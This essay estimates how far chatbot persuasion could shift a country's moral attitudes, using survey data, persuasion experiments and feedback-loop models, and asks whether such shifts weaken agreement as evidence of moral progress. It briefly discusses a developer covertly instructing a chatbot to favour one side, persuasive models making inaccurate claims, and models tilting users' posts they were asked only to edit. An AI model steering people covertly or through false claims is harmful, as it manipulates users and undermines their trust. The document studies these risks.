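Suppose half the people in a country each had one conversation with an AI told to persuade them, and every conversation argued for the same side. Most of a year later, the country's average attitude would probably have shifted by about one point out of 100. Ordinary AI use would shift it much less. Either shift could be several times larger if people kept returning to the subject, but it's unclear how the effects of repeated conversations combine.

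These estimates come from multiplying four numbers:

average shift = share of people reached × immediate effect × retention × net direction

The share reached includes only people who discuss the particular issue with AI, so someone who uses a chatbot only for recipes doesn't count as reached on euthanasia. Net direction is 0 if the influences cancel out and 1 if they all shift attitudes in the same direction.

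In the longest large follow-up, 1.9 points of the immediate effect remained. If 10% of people kept a shift of that size, all in the same direction, the population average would move by 0.10 × 1.9 = 0.19 points.

### How many people discuss moral questions with AI?

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users, equivalent to roughly a fifth of the world's adults. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) put the share at around a tenth in July 2025. But they found that nearly 80% of conversations were for practical guidance, information or writing.

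Far fewer people use AI for politics than use it at all. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that about half of US adults use chatbots, but only 8% were using them for information about the midterm elections. Other surveys give higher figures, probably because they asked broader questions. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) found that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. In *Views on AI in elections* (Verasight, 2026), 56% said they never use chatbots for information about politics, so up to 44% do so at least occasionally.

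Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sorted about 639,000 conversations, each from a different user, and found that roughly 6% asked for personal guidance. About three-quarters of those concerned health, careers, relationships or money. The remaining quarter covered ethics, parenting, legal matters, spirituality and personal development, so ethics was the main topic of at most about 1.4% of all conversations.

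This figure leaves out a lot of moral discussion. The researchers counted only people asking what they should do in their own lives, not people asking, for example, whether the death penalty is wrong. Many conversations about relationships must also involve moral questions, such as whether to forgive someone.

A small share of conversations can also involve a large share of people. If one conversation in 200 were about ethics, someone who had 200 conversations a year would have a 63% chance of at least one about ethics (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). But those conversations would cover many issues. An estimate that 10% of a population discusses the same moral question with AI in a year seems high for most questions, though it might be realistic for one in the news, such as assisted dying before a national vote.

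### Which way would the influence point?

In a campaign that uses AI to argue for one side, net direction is 1. For ordinary use, we can estimate it roughly from the models' political answers, as the share of liberal answers minus the share of conservative ones, divided by the sum of the two shares. Aldahoul and colleagues' counts give about 0.2 for Grok 4.1 Fast and about 0.75 for Qwen3 32B. This estimate assumes that liberal and conservative answers are equally persuasive, which nobody has shown.

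Flattery would reduce the net shift in any one direction, and its effects on the average might largely cancel out, since people on the far left and far right get news from chatbots about equally often (16% and 15%, according to The Decoder).

### Three estimates

These three cases use the effect left after most of a year.

| Case | Share reached | Lasting effect in those reached (points) | Net direction | Average shift (points) |
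|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI persuasion campaign, narrow reach | 10% | 1.9 | 1 | 0.19 |
| AI persuasion campaign, wide reach | 50% | 1.9 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Ordinary use | 20% | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.035 |

The wide campaign is close to an upper limit for a single conversation, because half the country would have to spend about 14 minutes discussing one issue with a chatbot built to persuade. The lasting effect of 1.9 points is also uncertain, with a range of 0.4 to 3.3, so the average shift across the population could be anywhere from 0.2 to about 1.7 points.

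The ordinary-use case is much more speculative. It starts from the 2.5-point difference between people who read AI summaries of historical events and people who read Wikipedia. It then assumes, without direct evidence, that 14% of that difference would last, as in the persuasion study. On familiar subjects like gun control, there may be no immediate effect, and so no population shift.

### How many people would change sides?

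To convert points into people changing sides, we need to know how many are close to the midpoint. Suppose attitudes follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 30. The share of people within one point just below the midpoint is then about:

1 / (30 × √(2π)) = 0.0133, or 1.3%

A one-point shift would therefore move about 1.3% of people across the midpoint. In a country with 260 million adults, roughly the number in the United States, the narrow campaign would move 0.25% of adults (about 660,000 people), the wide campaign 1.3% (about 3.3 million) and ordinary use 0.05% (about 120,000).

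The result depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. If opinion were split into two equal camps, centred on 20 and 80, each with a standard deviation of 10, the overall standard deviation would still be about 32. But hardly anyone would be near the middle, so a one-point shift would change the side of only 0.04% of people, about a thirtieth as many as in a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. The conversion also assumes that people near the midpoint move as far as everyone else.

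*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) provides data for a rough check of the conversion. In its first experiment, with 5,198 people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Average attitudes on a five-point immigration index moved by 0.363, or about 9 points out of 100. Support for the tuition policy rose by about 13 percentage points, or 1.4 for each point of attitude change. Five weeks later, the attitude shift was about 5 points and the rise in support was about 5 percentage points, a ratio of about 1. The index included two other questions, so the match needn't be exact, but the conversion seems to be about the right size.

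### Can a persuasive chatbot find an audience?

Sceptics of AI's political influence often focus on what share of the population it would reach. Researchers pay participants to talk to a chatbot, but a political campaign has to get people's attention first.

Chen and colleagues' chatbots did no better than older methods, even with people who were paying attention. In the first experiment, a three-minute video of a teacher describing his undocumented students worked as well as the chatbot, immediately and five weeks later. In the second, with 5,267 people and three policies, campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds were about as persuasive as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models told to give lots of information might do better, since they beat even elite debaters in typed conversations.

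Chen and colleagues then tried to find out what it would cost to bring people to a chatbot. They advertised on Meta, first offering people no payment and then offering $1 per conversation. They also priced conversations on Prolific, a site where people take surveys for money.

| How people reached the chatbot | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid, through Meta ads | $3.68 | $74 |
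| Meta ads offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

To get the last column, they divided the cost of a conversation by the 5-percentage-point effect that remained after five weeks. For example, $2.39 / 0.05 is about $48. They estimate that persuading a voter with ordinary video ads costs $100.

This makes chatbots look cheaper, but only because the researchers assumed that ads have 1% of their experimental effect in the real world, where people ignore them, and left the chatbot's effect at 100%. To be cautious, they chose the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted. The median estimate was 14%.

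An ad costs about 5 cents per view. If a share d of the 5-point effect survives outside the experiment, the cost per persuaded voter is $0.05 / (0.05 × d), or $1 / d. That is $100 if 1% of the effect survives and about $7 if 14% does. Ads are cheaper per persuaded voter than even the cheapest chatbot conversations once d exceeds about 2%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, especially since people who came through Meta seemed less engaged than people on Prolific.

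A bigger problem for campaigns is that few people want to talk to a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta ads offering payment, only 73 wrote at least two messages. If 130 million American adults saw such an ad and responded at the same rate, the result would be about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters. The chatbot would reach under 1% of those adults, a far smaller share than even the narrow campaign.

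In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue more generally against large effects. They say that people overestimated AI's influence on the 2024 elections and that traditional sources of influence mattered far more. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* summarises their reasons, including the difficulty of persuading people en masse and reaching the right audience, and the limited benefit of tailoring political messages with AI.

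This is a good reason not to predict an election from an effect measured in an experiment. But it is weaker evidence about moral attitudes over many years, especially on unfamiliar questions such as the welfare of farmed shrimp. ChatGPT also had a much smaller audience in 2024.

The main reply to the sceptics is that popular chatbots already have people's attention, so nobody has to buy ads to start a conversation. AP-NORC (2026) found that the share of US adults who use a chatbot daily rose from 6% in 2024 to 11% in 2026. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes voters who ask AI to research their ballot and even choose a candidate.

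A company that runs a popular chatbot would avoid most of Chen and colleagues' costs. Running the model cost them only about 5 cents per conversation, which would be $1 per persuaded voter with the same 5-point effect. This assumes that the company's chatbot argues as hard for one side as the experimental one did, and that users put up with it.

At the moment, companies whose chatbots have huge audiences mostly don't seem to be trying to change people's politics, while campaigns that want a chatbot to persuade people have to pay for an audience. The sceptics' argument about exposure would be much weaker if a company with hundreds of millions of users quietly instructed its chatbot to favour one side, though it would still apply to everyone else trying to persuade people with chatbots.

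### What if people keep coming back?

A daily user might discuss the same moral question more than once. The effect of these repeated conversations depends on whether the shifts add up, level off, or whether each conversation only restores a shift that has faded.

If they add up, every conversation leaves another 1.9 points behind. If they level off, there is a limit to how far the AI can move someone, and each conversation covers the same share of the remaining distance. With a limit of M points, the lasting shift after n conversations is:

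M × [1 − (1 − 1.9 / M)ⁿ]

If each new conversation only replaces what was left of the last one's effect, the lasting shift never exceeds 1.9 points. The table compares the three cases, with an arbitrary limit of 10 points for the second.

| Conversations on the issue | Effects add (points) | Effects level off (points) | Effects renew (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
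| 12 | 22.8 | 9.2 | 1.9 |
| 52 | 98.8 | 10.0 | 1.9 |

Suppose half the population had 12 such conversations, all arguing for the same side, and support started at 50%. With the same bell-shaped distribution as before, support would end up at about 64% if the effects added, 56% if they levelled off and 51% if each conversation only renewed the effect of the previous one. So how the effects combine could matter more than any uncertainty about a single conversation.

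No study seems to have established which pattern is right. Chen and colleagues, like most researchers in this area, tested only one persuasive conversation per person. They expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust and feel attached to them, which would make later conversations more effective than earlier ones.

The effects of repeated conversations seem more likely to level off, at least on a single issue. They can't keep adding up at the same rate for long, because weekly conversations would then move someone almost from one end of the scale to the other within a year. AI also seems to persuade mostly by supplying information, and by the tenth conversation about prison reform it will probably be repeating itself. People might also grow suspicious of a chatbot that always takes the same side. But a chatbot could raise a new aspect of the issue each time, or remind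 someone of an old argument just as they were forgetting it.

Repeated conversations would make a larger difference while they continued, even if each one only restored the original shift. With the illustrative fading curve used earlier, a shift of 12.9 points falls to about 5 points after a month. If another conversation restores it every month, the person's attitude is on average about 8 points from where it would otherwise be. If 10% of people had these monthly conversations, the population average would move by about 0.8 points, four times as much as in the narrow campaign. If half the population had them, it would move by about 4 points.

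But few people would discuss the same moral question with AI every month for years. Regular renewal is more plausible for a broader question, such as whether people should put their own interests before others', because it can come up in conversations about work, family and money. We don't yet know whether ordinary advice on those subjects pushes people in a consistent direction.

To find out how the effects of repeated conversations combine, researchers could randomly assign people to have one, four or twelve conversations about the same issue. Everyone would have their last conversation on the same day, and researchers would measure their attitudes six months later. They could also vary whether the chatbot repeats its arguments or makes new ones.

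### Friends, clergy and other chatbots

People who talk with AI may pass their new views on to others. If each point of attitude change in one person produces a total of r points in other people, and those people pass on their own shifts at the same rate, the total effect is 1 / (1 − r) times the direct one. The population shift is then a quarter larger than the direct effect if r = 0.2, and twice as large if r = 0.5.

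Nobody seems to have measured r for attitudes changed by AI. It's probably small for a shift of one or two points, since few people would notice such a change in themselves, let alone argue for their new view. But AI can also spread a view without persuading the person who passes it on. In the writing experiments, a biased assistant changed what people wrote in a mock social media post. If someone accepts the assistant's suggestion to save time, their readers see the argument even if the writer's own opinion stays the same.

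Other influences may offset the effect of AI. Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, asked 695 Americans how often they seek moral advice from chatbots and from 13 other sources, none of them religious. People who asked chatbots more often also tended to ask the other sources more often. More religious people consulted AI more often, mostly because they sought moral advice more often in general. Many of the people AI reaches may therefore also hear from friends and clergy. Likewise, 22% of the people who asked Claude for guidance mentioned seeking support elsewhere, and others may have done so without mentioning it.

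The shift across a population depends on the difference between AI's influence and the influence it replaces. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT whether to report a colleague who is stealing, and the answer makes them 5 points more favourable to reporting. If they would otherwise have asked a friend who moved them 4 points in the same direction, AI has added only 1 point. If the friend would have made them less favourable, AI has added more than 5. Anthropic points out that researchers can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom users would have asked instead.

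Most persuasion experiments measure how far AI moves people without comparing that to how far their usual sources would have moved them. This could make the population estimates too high or too low. If two equally effective AI campaigns argue opposite sides and each reach a different half of the population, the net shift would be zero even though they influenced everyone.

### Models that learn from their users

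The estimates so far treat a model's influence as fixed. But developers train new models partly on what people write and which answers they prefer. A model could therefore shift its users' views, and a new model trained partly on those views could shift them again.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this loop mathematically. One AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Everyone makes their own imperfect measurements and tells the AI what they believe. The AI combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. People treat the report as independent evidence, although their own beliefs helped to produce it, so they count the same evidence twice and become too confident. The AI then learns from these overconfident beliefs, and the error repeats in the next round.

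In the model, λ₁ is how much weight the AI gives each person's belief, and λ₂ is how much weight each person gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means treating another's belief as being as trustworthy as one's own. Qiu and colleagues proved that the group never settles on the truth when:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, this happens if both weights are slightly above 0.1. In simulations, the group's belief moved towards the truth when the left side was 0.9. When it was 1.1, the group settled confidently on a false answer in every run.

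This threshold depends on how training combines people's views, so the number of users alone isn't enough to determine whether a real system has crossed it. ChatGPT has over a billion users, but the weight on each person probably shrinks as the number of people grows. If the AI gives all its users together only as much weight as one person, then λ₁ = 1 / (N − 1), and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1. False beliefs would then lock in only if people trusted the AI more than themselves.

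The model also suits factual questions better than moral ones. It assumes there is a right answer and people keep collecting evidence of it, but people disagree about whether moral questions have right answers and what would count as evidence. It also leaves out conversations between people, which could either correct a shared mistake or spread it. The double counting carries over to moral questions most easily. If a million people agree with a chatbot that learned its view from them, their agreement shouldn't make anyone much more confident in that view.

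Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, which played people with different views on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had read all their opinions. In every case, their views ended up close together near one extreme. But the researchers had told the copies how far to trust the authority, and copies of one model may defer to it much more readily than people would.

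The researchers analysed a public collection of 837,989 conversations between real users and ChatGPT. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in what users wrote. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downward each time a new version of a model replaced an old one. Among the most active 1% of users, new versions were associated with less variety on all six measures, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

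These findings justify further study but don't show that people's moral views are converging. A person can write about fewer subjects without changing their mind about any of them, and something else may have changed when the new versions came out. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and aren't certain why variety fell.

A feedback loop between models and their users, if one exists, could increase the average shift in the same way as the spread of views between people. If each new model passes back a fifth of the shift in its users, the total shift ends up a quarter larger. If each passes back all of it, the shift keeps growing until something else stops it. Developers could break the loop, because they decide what to train on and how the assistant should behave. Since assistant training seems to produce most of the models' political lean, a developer's choices could change what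 a model tells hundreds of millions of people much faster than drift in its users' opinions would.

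## Could the shift alter the evidence for moral progress?

Nearly all the moral changes that people usually cite as progress happened before chatbots existed, so AI can't have caused them. One campaign of AI conversations also wouldn't shift a country's moral attitudes nearly as far as those changes did. But AI could change which side has a national majority when opinion is almost evenly split, and it could easily change the result in a small panel whose members all consult a chatbot just before they vote.

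Such a shift wouldn't necessarily spoil the evidence. People's later judgment may be better than their earlier one if a chatbot gave them accurate facts they didn't have. But if it could have talked them into either side, their agreement may be very weak evidence of which side is right.

### Who treats agreement as evidence?

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer (2016) makes the most direct argument from moral change to moral truth. As a moral realist, he thinks some moral claims are objectively true and people can know some of them. Critics reply that emotions, culture and evolution produce our moral beliefs, and that none of these would lead us to objective truths.

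Huemer answers that over the past few centuries, people have turned against slavery, torture, wars of conquest and laws that kept women from voting. He calls this trend liberal, in the very broad sense of treating people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity and opposing needless violence and coercion. Nearly every ethicist today is a liberal in this sense, so the word has little to do with American party politics.

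The changes span many separate issues but fit one outlook, and they have gone in the same direction for centuries in almost every country. Huemer argues that random cultural drift wouldn't produce this pattern. Biological evolution is far too slow to explain how quickly open racism became unacceptable in the United States after the 1960s. Local causes don't explain the worldwide pattern either. For example, Lincoln's aim of winning a war, which was part of why he freed slaves, doesn't explain why every other country abolished slavery too. Huemer concludes that liberal values spread because they are correct and people gradually recognised this, much as scientists in different countries came to agree on the age of the Earth.

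This argument was controversial before AI was a factor. In *Explaining historical moral convergence*, Hopster (2019) accepts that there seems to have been a global liberal shift but argues that the shift makes more sense if moral realism is false.

AI would add an explanation for moral convergence that Huemer didn't have to consider. People in many countries now use the same few models, and those models tend to lean the same way. If moral opinion in Brazil, Japan and Kenya converged over the next 30 years, the change could cover many issues, fit one outlook and reach every country because people had consulted the same models. Future convergence would therefore be weaker evidence of moral progress, though the evidence from past centuries would be unaffected.

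The philosopher Philip Kitcher puts more weight on how people reach agreement. Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress* describes his view that people make moral progress when they change their practices to overcome problems, and that the best way to do so starts from an ideal conversation that includes everyone's perspective. According to the publisher's summary of Kitcher's book *Moral progress* (2021), real societies go wrong when people ignore the complaints of the oppressed, or when the oppressed have absorbed their society's judgments and don't complain. On this account, a survey majority wouldn't be strong evidence of moral progress, but agreement after a good discussion could be, and AI can now take part in such discussions.

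Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worry that AI could lock in today's moral mistakes, so in *ProgressGym* they built tests for models that learn from past moral change. They trained 18 language models, two per century, on texts from the 13th to the 21st century to stand in for the people of each period. In one test, an AI and these simulated people influence each other, and the score depends on how close the simulated people come to the values of later centuries.

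This approach assumes that later values are better, although the researchers call it value-neutral because they don't decide in advance which direction counts as progress. Their texts end in 2022, so chatbots had almost no chance to affect them. Suppose someone extended the collection to 2050, and AI had meanwhile raised support for some practice from 50 to 55 out of 100. A model that pushed the simulated people of 2020 towards 55 would then be scored as making progress, whether or not the practice was good.

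### How fast have moral views changed?

Attitudes to same-sex relationships are a good test case, because several surveys have tracked them for decades. Kitcher counts acceptance of these relationships as a standard example of moral progress, though an unusually fast one.

Gallup (2026) has asked Americans since 2001 whether gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable. The US General Social Survey has asked since 1973 how wrong it is for two adults of the same sex to have sex. In Britain, the World Values Survey asks people to rate how justifiable homosexuality is on a scale from 1 to 10. King's College London's *A growing liberalisation* (2023) counts ratings from 8 to 10 as "justifiable".

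| Survey and answer | Period | Change | Percentage points a year | Margin of error in one survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, "morally acceptable" | 2001–2022 | 40% to 71% | +1.5 | ±5 |
| Gallup, "morally acceptable" | 2022–2026 | 71% to 62% | −2.3 | ±5 |
| General Social Survey, "not wrong at all" | 1973–1990 | 11% to 13% | +0.1 | ±2 |
| General Social Survey, "not wrong at all" | 1990–2022 | 13% to 61% | +1.5 | ±2 |
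| World Values Survey, Britain, "justifiable" | 1981–2009 | 12% to 33% | +0.8 | ±3 |
| World Values Survey, Britain, "justifiable" | 2009–2022 | 33% to 66% | +2.5 | ±3 |

The General Social Survey percentages come from unweighted counts of people who chose one of the four standard answers. The margins of error for that survey and the British one assume simple random samples, so the real margins are somewhat wider. Gallup changed its wording from "homosexual behavior" to "gay or lesbian relations", which may account for a little of the rise.

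People became more permissive about some things but not others. British views on bribery and fare dodging barely changed over the same four decades, and Downey's *Sexual morality* found little change in American views of extramarital sex. The trend also isn't worldwide. In the King's College London comparison, 81% of people in Sweden called homosexuality justifiable, compared with 7% in China and 3% in South Korea.

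The earlier population estimates look small beside these changes. An AI campaign that reached half the country would leave about 1.3% of people on the opposite side of the issue after most of a year. That equals about ten months of change at the American pace of 1.5 percentage points a year. The effect of the narrow campaign equals two months of change, and the effect of ordinary use equals about 12 days.

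Even these figures are probably too high for this issue, because they assume that many people are near the middle. In the 2014 General Social Survey, when Americans were almost evenly split, 41% said same-sex relations were always wrong, 49% said they were not wrong at all, and only 10% chose one of the two answers in between. People who give the same answer may differ in how strongly they hold it, but a shift of a point or two probably wouldn't change many answers.

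### When would a shift show up?

The effect of a single campaign would be too small to distinguish from sampling error. If one poll has a margin of 5 percentage points, the difference between two polls has a margin of about 7 (5 × √2). Two surveys would need about 24,000 people each (16 × 0.25 / 0.013²) for an 80% chance of detecting a change of 1.3 percentage points. Gallup's 2026 sample was about 750 people. Detecting the shift from ordinary use would take about 16 million people per survey.

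Political events can also hide an AI effect. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that acceptance of gay and lesbian relations has fallen by 21 percentage points among Republicans since 2022 and has hardly changed among Democrats. Gallup notes that conservative leaders were campaigning against diversity programmes at the time. Chatbots were also spreading when the fall began, but most models lean liberal in the American sense, so any effect they had should have raised acceptance. If AI did raise it by one percentage point, the increase would be undetectable within the overall nine-point drop.

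AI influence would look like an ordinary trend if it kept growing. If the wide campaign ran every year and its effects added up, about 1.3% of people would change sides each year, nearly the American pace. If each campaign only renewed the effect of the last one, opinion would shift once and then stay at the new level.

But if AI use spreads gradually, even that one-time shift could look like a steady trend. Suppose the share of people who discuss an issue with an AI every month rises from zero to half the population over ten years, and the AI always argues for the same side. By the earlier estimate, the average attitude would end up about 4 points higher, and about 5% of people would have crossed the midpoint, or half a percentage point a year. That is a third of the American pace. Fitting a line through eleven yearly polls of Gallup's size could just about detect the rise. It would stop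 when AI use stopped spreading, but real moral trends also level off, so the shape of the curve wouldn't show what had caused it.

A small shift can reverse a majority more easily when opinion is almost evenly split. Gallup found Americans split 48% to 48% on same-sex relations in 2008, and in 2026 it found that 52% considered the death penalty morally acceptable. If AI raised true support for something from 49.35% to 50.65%, it would reverse the result of a vote in which everyone took part. In a poll with Gallup's margin of error, the same shift would raise the chance of finding a majority from about 40% to 60%.

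A shift from 49% to 51% would hardly strengthen the evidence for moral progress, though a newspaper might then report that most people had come to accept the practice. The General Social Survey figure rose from 49% to 52% between 2014 and 2016, but neither result was clearly different from an even split. A case for progress that depends on which side of 50% a survey falls is weak with or without AI.

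### Influence on people who don't ask AI

AI can also affect people who never discuss a moral question with it, by changing what other people write to them. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, had nine language models write or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to keep the original meaning. The models still shifted the opinions in the posts, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism, and models from different companies mostly shifted them in the same direction.

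Asking a model for its opinion wouldn't reliably reveal how its edits tilt people's posts. The models tended to speak well of atheism when asked directly, but when they edited people's posts, they tilted them against it.

Tsirtsis and colleagues then modelled what happens when AI edits everything people in a social network read from each other. Each person's opinion is a mix of their original view and what others seem to think. In the simplest case, everyone starts with the same opinion x₀ and gives it weight λ. Each edit moves an opinion a fraction (1 − m) of the way towards the AI's preferred point ν. Opinion then settles at a new level, and the shift is:

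(1 − λ) × (1 − m) × (ν − x₀) / [1 − m × (1 − λ)]

Suppose everyone starts at 50 out of 100, and each edit moves a post a tenth of the way towards 70, so a post at 50 moves 2 points. If people give their original view a weight of 20%, opinion ends up 5.7 points higher, nearly three times the effect of one edit. At a weight of 50%, it ends up only 1.8 points higher. Whether a network amplifies the tilt therefore depends on how firmly people hold their original views, which probably varies between a new topic and one they have argued about for years. The paper measured the edits on real posts but only simulated their effect on readers.

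### A panel that asks AI first

A chatbot can shift opinion on a panel much more easily than in a country. Suppose 101 people must vote on a question on which support is exactly 50%, and each of them talks to a chatbot told to argue in favour just before voting. Because the chatbot reaches everyone, its effect has no time to fade, and all the influence is in the same direction, support on the panel shifts by the full immediate effect.

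The AI persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' study shifted attitudes by 13.9 points, about 15 times the average shift from the wide campaign. A shift that large would raise expected support from 50% to 68%, assuming the same bell-shaped spread of opinion as before, and would make a majority almost certain. Even a slant of 2.5 points, like the difference between the AI and Wikipedia summaries, would raise the chance of a majority from 50% to about 75%.

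Researchers who use AI in real panels usually give it a more neutral role. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), the AI was a mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the theorist Jürgen Habermas. People in groups of about five each wrote a private opinion on a question of British policy. The system drafted possible group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and returned the ones likely to rank highest. Members ranked these statements, criticised the winner in private, and then ranked revised versions.

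Agreement within groups, measured as the gap between the percentages of members on each side, rose by about 8 percentage points. A group split four to one scores 60 on this measure. In the first of three samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. People who only read and rated one another's opinions didn't converge, so the group statements seem to have caused the convergence. But AI may not have been essential, because in an exploratory analysis, convergence was similar in rounds where participants preferred a human mediator's statement.

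Tessler and colleagues also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. On five of the nine questions, there was some evidence that opinion moved the same way across groups. The share who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The assembly spent about 15 minutes on each question, whereas a change of 12 percentage points would take eight years at the pace American attitudes to same-sex relations have changed.

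Support for encouraging national pride also rose, and views on Brexit didn't move, so a left-leaning AI doesn't obviously explain these results. Tessler and colleagues also checked whether groups moved further towards a position when the AI's statements leaned that way. They found no significant relationship (p = 0.15) and concluded that AI bias hadn't driven the shifts.

That conclusion is too strong. The estimate pointed towards an AI effect, though it could be chance. The test also compared groups with one another, so it would have missed a slant equally strong in all of them. No comparison assembly discussed the same questions without AI, so the asylum shift might have come from the AI's wording, from other people's reasons, or just from thinking about asylum for 15 minutes.

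A newer experiment did have comparison groups. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to do one of three seven-minute tasks before discussing a policy in groups of three. Some talked to a chatbot that asked about their reasons and opposing views without taking a side. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

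Before the group discussion, 13.8% of the chatbot users had switched between supporting, opposing and being neutral, compared with 6.4% of those who watched the video. After the discussion, the total change was about the same in both groups (0.73 and 0.79 steps on a seven-point scale), and the direction of change didn't differ. The chatbot seems to have brought forward changes that the discussion would have produced anyway. If the panels had voted straight after using the chatbot, its influence would have looked much larger.

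Li and colleagues also found that the chatbot users had better discussions (d = 0.31). The same language model served as the chatbot and graded the discussions, so it might have given higher grades to its own style of argument. The researchers compared its grades with another model's and checked a sample of 108 messages by hand, which makes this less of a worry.

These results apply to panels whose members deliberate themselves. *Habermolt* (2026) explores having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because few people have time to keep reading and replying. If all the representatives ran on one model, they could share its slant no matter how much the people they represented disagreed.

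### Does their agreement still count?

Suppose a moral view has a 50% chance of being right. A panel without AI endorses it 70% of the time if it is right and 30% of the time if it is wrong. If the panel endorses the view, its chance of being right goes up to 70%.

Now suppose every member first talks to a chatbot told to argue for the view, and the panel endorses the view 97% of the time if it is right and 93% if it is wrong. An endorsement raises the chance that the view is right only to 0.97 / (0.97 + 0.93), or 51%. The panel is more united than before, but its endorsement provides almost no evidence about whether the view is right.

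This worry is realistic because chatbots in experiments by Lyu and colleagues, Teng and colleagues, and others could push people's moral judgments in either direction.

People's agreement can still be evidence even if AI could have persuaded them of either side. A maths teacher could probably convince a class of a false theorem, but the class's belief in a theorem is still decent evidence that it's true, because teachers normally choose what to teach by whether it's true. How much the agreement is worth therefore depends on why the AI argued for one side. If a campaign or a developer picked the side, the panel's agreement is mostly evidence of what they wanted people to think. That might be worth something, but it should count as one opinion rather than 101.

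Huemer gives the extreme case of someone whose moral beliefs come from a capricious hypnotist. Those beliefs are no guide to the truth, because the hypnotist didn't choose them for being true. A chatbot that has learned from centuries of moral argument is surely a better guide than the hypnotist, but how much better depends on how its developers trained and instructed it.

The best reply to the worry is that people often judge badly because they don't know the facts. Suppose a panel approves of long solitary confinement because its members think it does prisoners no lasting harm. If a chatbot shows them sound evidence that it does, they may change their minds. Their new judgment would be better informed, so it would be odd to discard it because AI had influenced it.

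There is some evidence that requiring accurate arguments helps the correct side in factual disputes. When GPT-4o had to use accurate arguments, it was much better at debunking conspiracy theories than at promoting them. Such a requirement could make a panel's agreement informative again, but it would help much less when people disagree only about values, because both sides can argue from true premises.

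People's moral views were also influenced by others before AI. Kitcher worries about judgments that oppressed people absorb from their society. A woman who has always heard that husbands should control their wives' money may say that she has no complaint. If a chatbot tells her how other couples manage their money and she changes her mind, it has influenced her, but so did the people she heard from before. To show that AI has made the evidence for moral progress worse, a critic would have to show that its influence depends less on good reasons than the influence it replaced.

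### How to tell better judgment from mere influence

The easiest way to check whether AI has shifted moral attitudes is to compare people who use it with people who don't, but this is also the least reliable way. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 81% of people aged 18 to 34 accepted gay and lesbian relations, compared with 48% of those aged 55 and over. If 60% of AI users and 30% of non-users were in the younger group, and the rest in the older one, acceptance would be about 10 percentage points higher among users even if AI had influenced nobody. Following the same people over time would help, but AI may also influence non-users through AI-edited posts they read.

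Researchers could avoid the age problem by randomising access, giving some panels an AI adviser and others the same amount of time with a balanced written briefing. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30, they would need about 580 people per condition, or six panels of 101, to detect a 5-point difference. They would need more in practice because panel members influence one another. The experiment would show how far the AI moved people's judgments, but not whether it improved them.

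For that, researchers would have to check what the AI said, since the most persuasive chatbots in the 2025 policy study made many inaccurate claims. If panel members returned to their old view after learning which claims were false, those claims had probably caused the shift. Researchers should also test whether people know the facts that count against their new view, because the AI summaries of the Seattle strike contained accurate facts and still shifted readers' views.

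The last check is whether people keep their judgment after hearing the best case for the other side. Half the panels could hear the argument in favour first, and the other half could hear the argument against first. If support starts at 50 and both halves end up around 56, people have probably weighed the arguments. If support ends at 58 where the case in favour came last and at 42 where the case against came last, they have mostly followed the last speaker. The military cadets with the robot or human adviser looked more like people who follow the last speaker.

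A judgment could pass this test and still be wrong, because both sides may have left out the same thing. A panel in 1750 that heard one adviser argue for harsher punishment of slaves and another argue for milder punishment might have reached a stable, well-informed view without anyone asking whether there should be slaves at all. Two chatbots trained on much the same text could also both leave out an important question.
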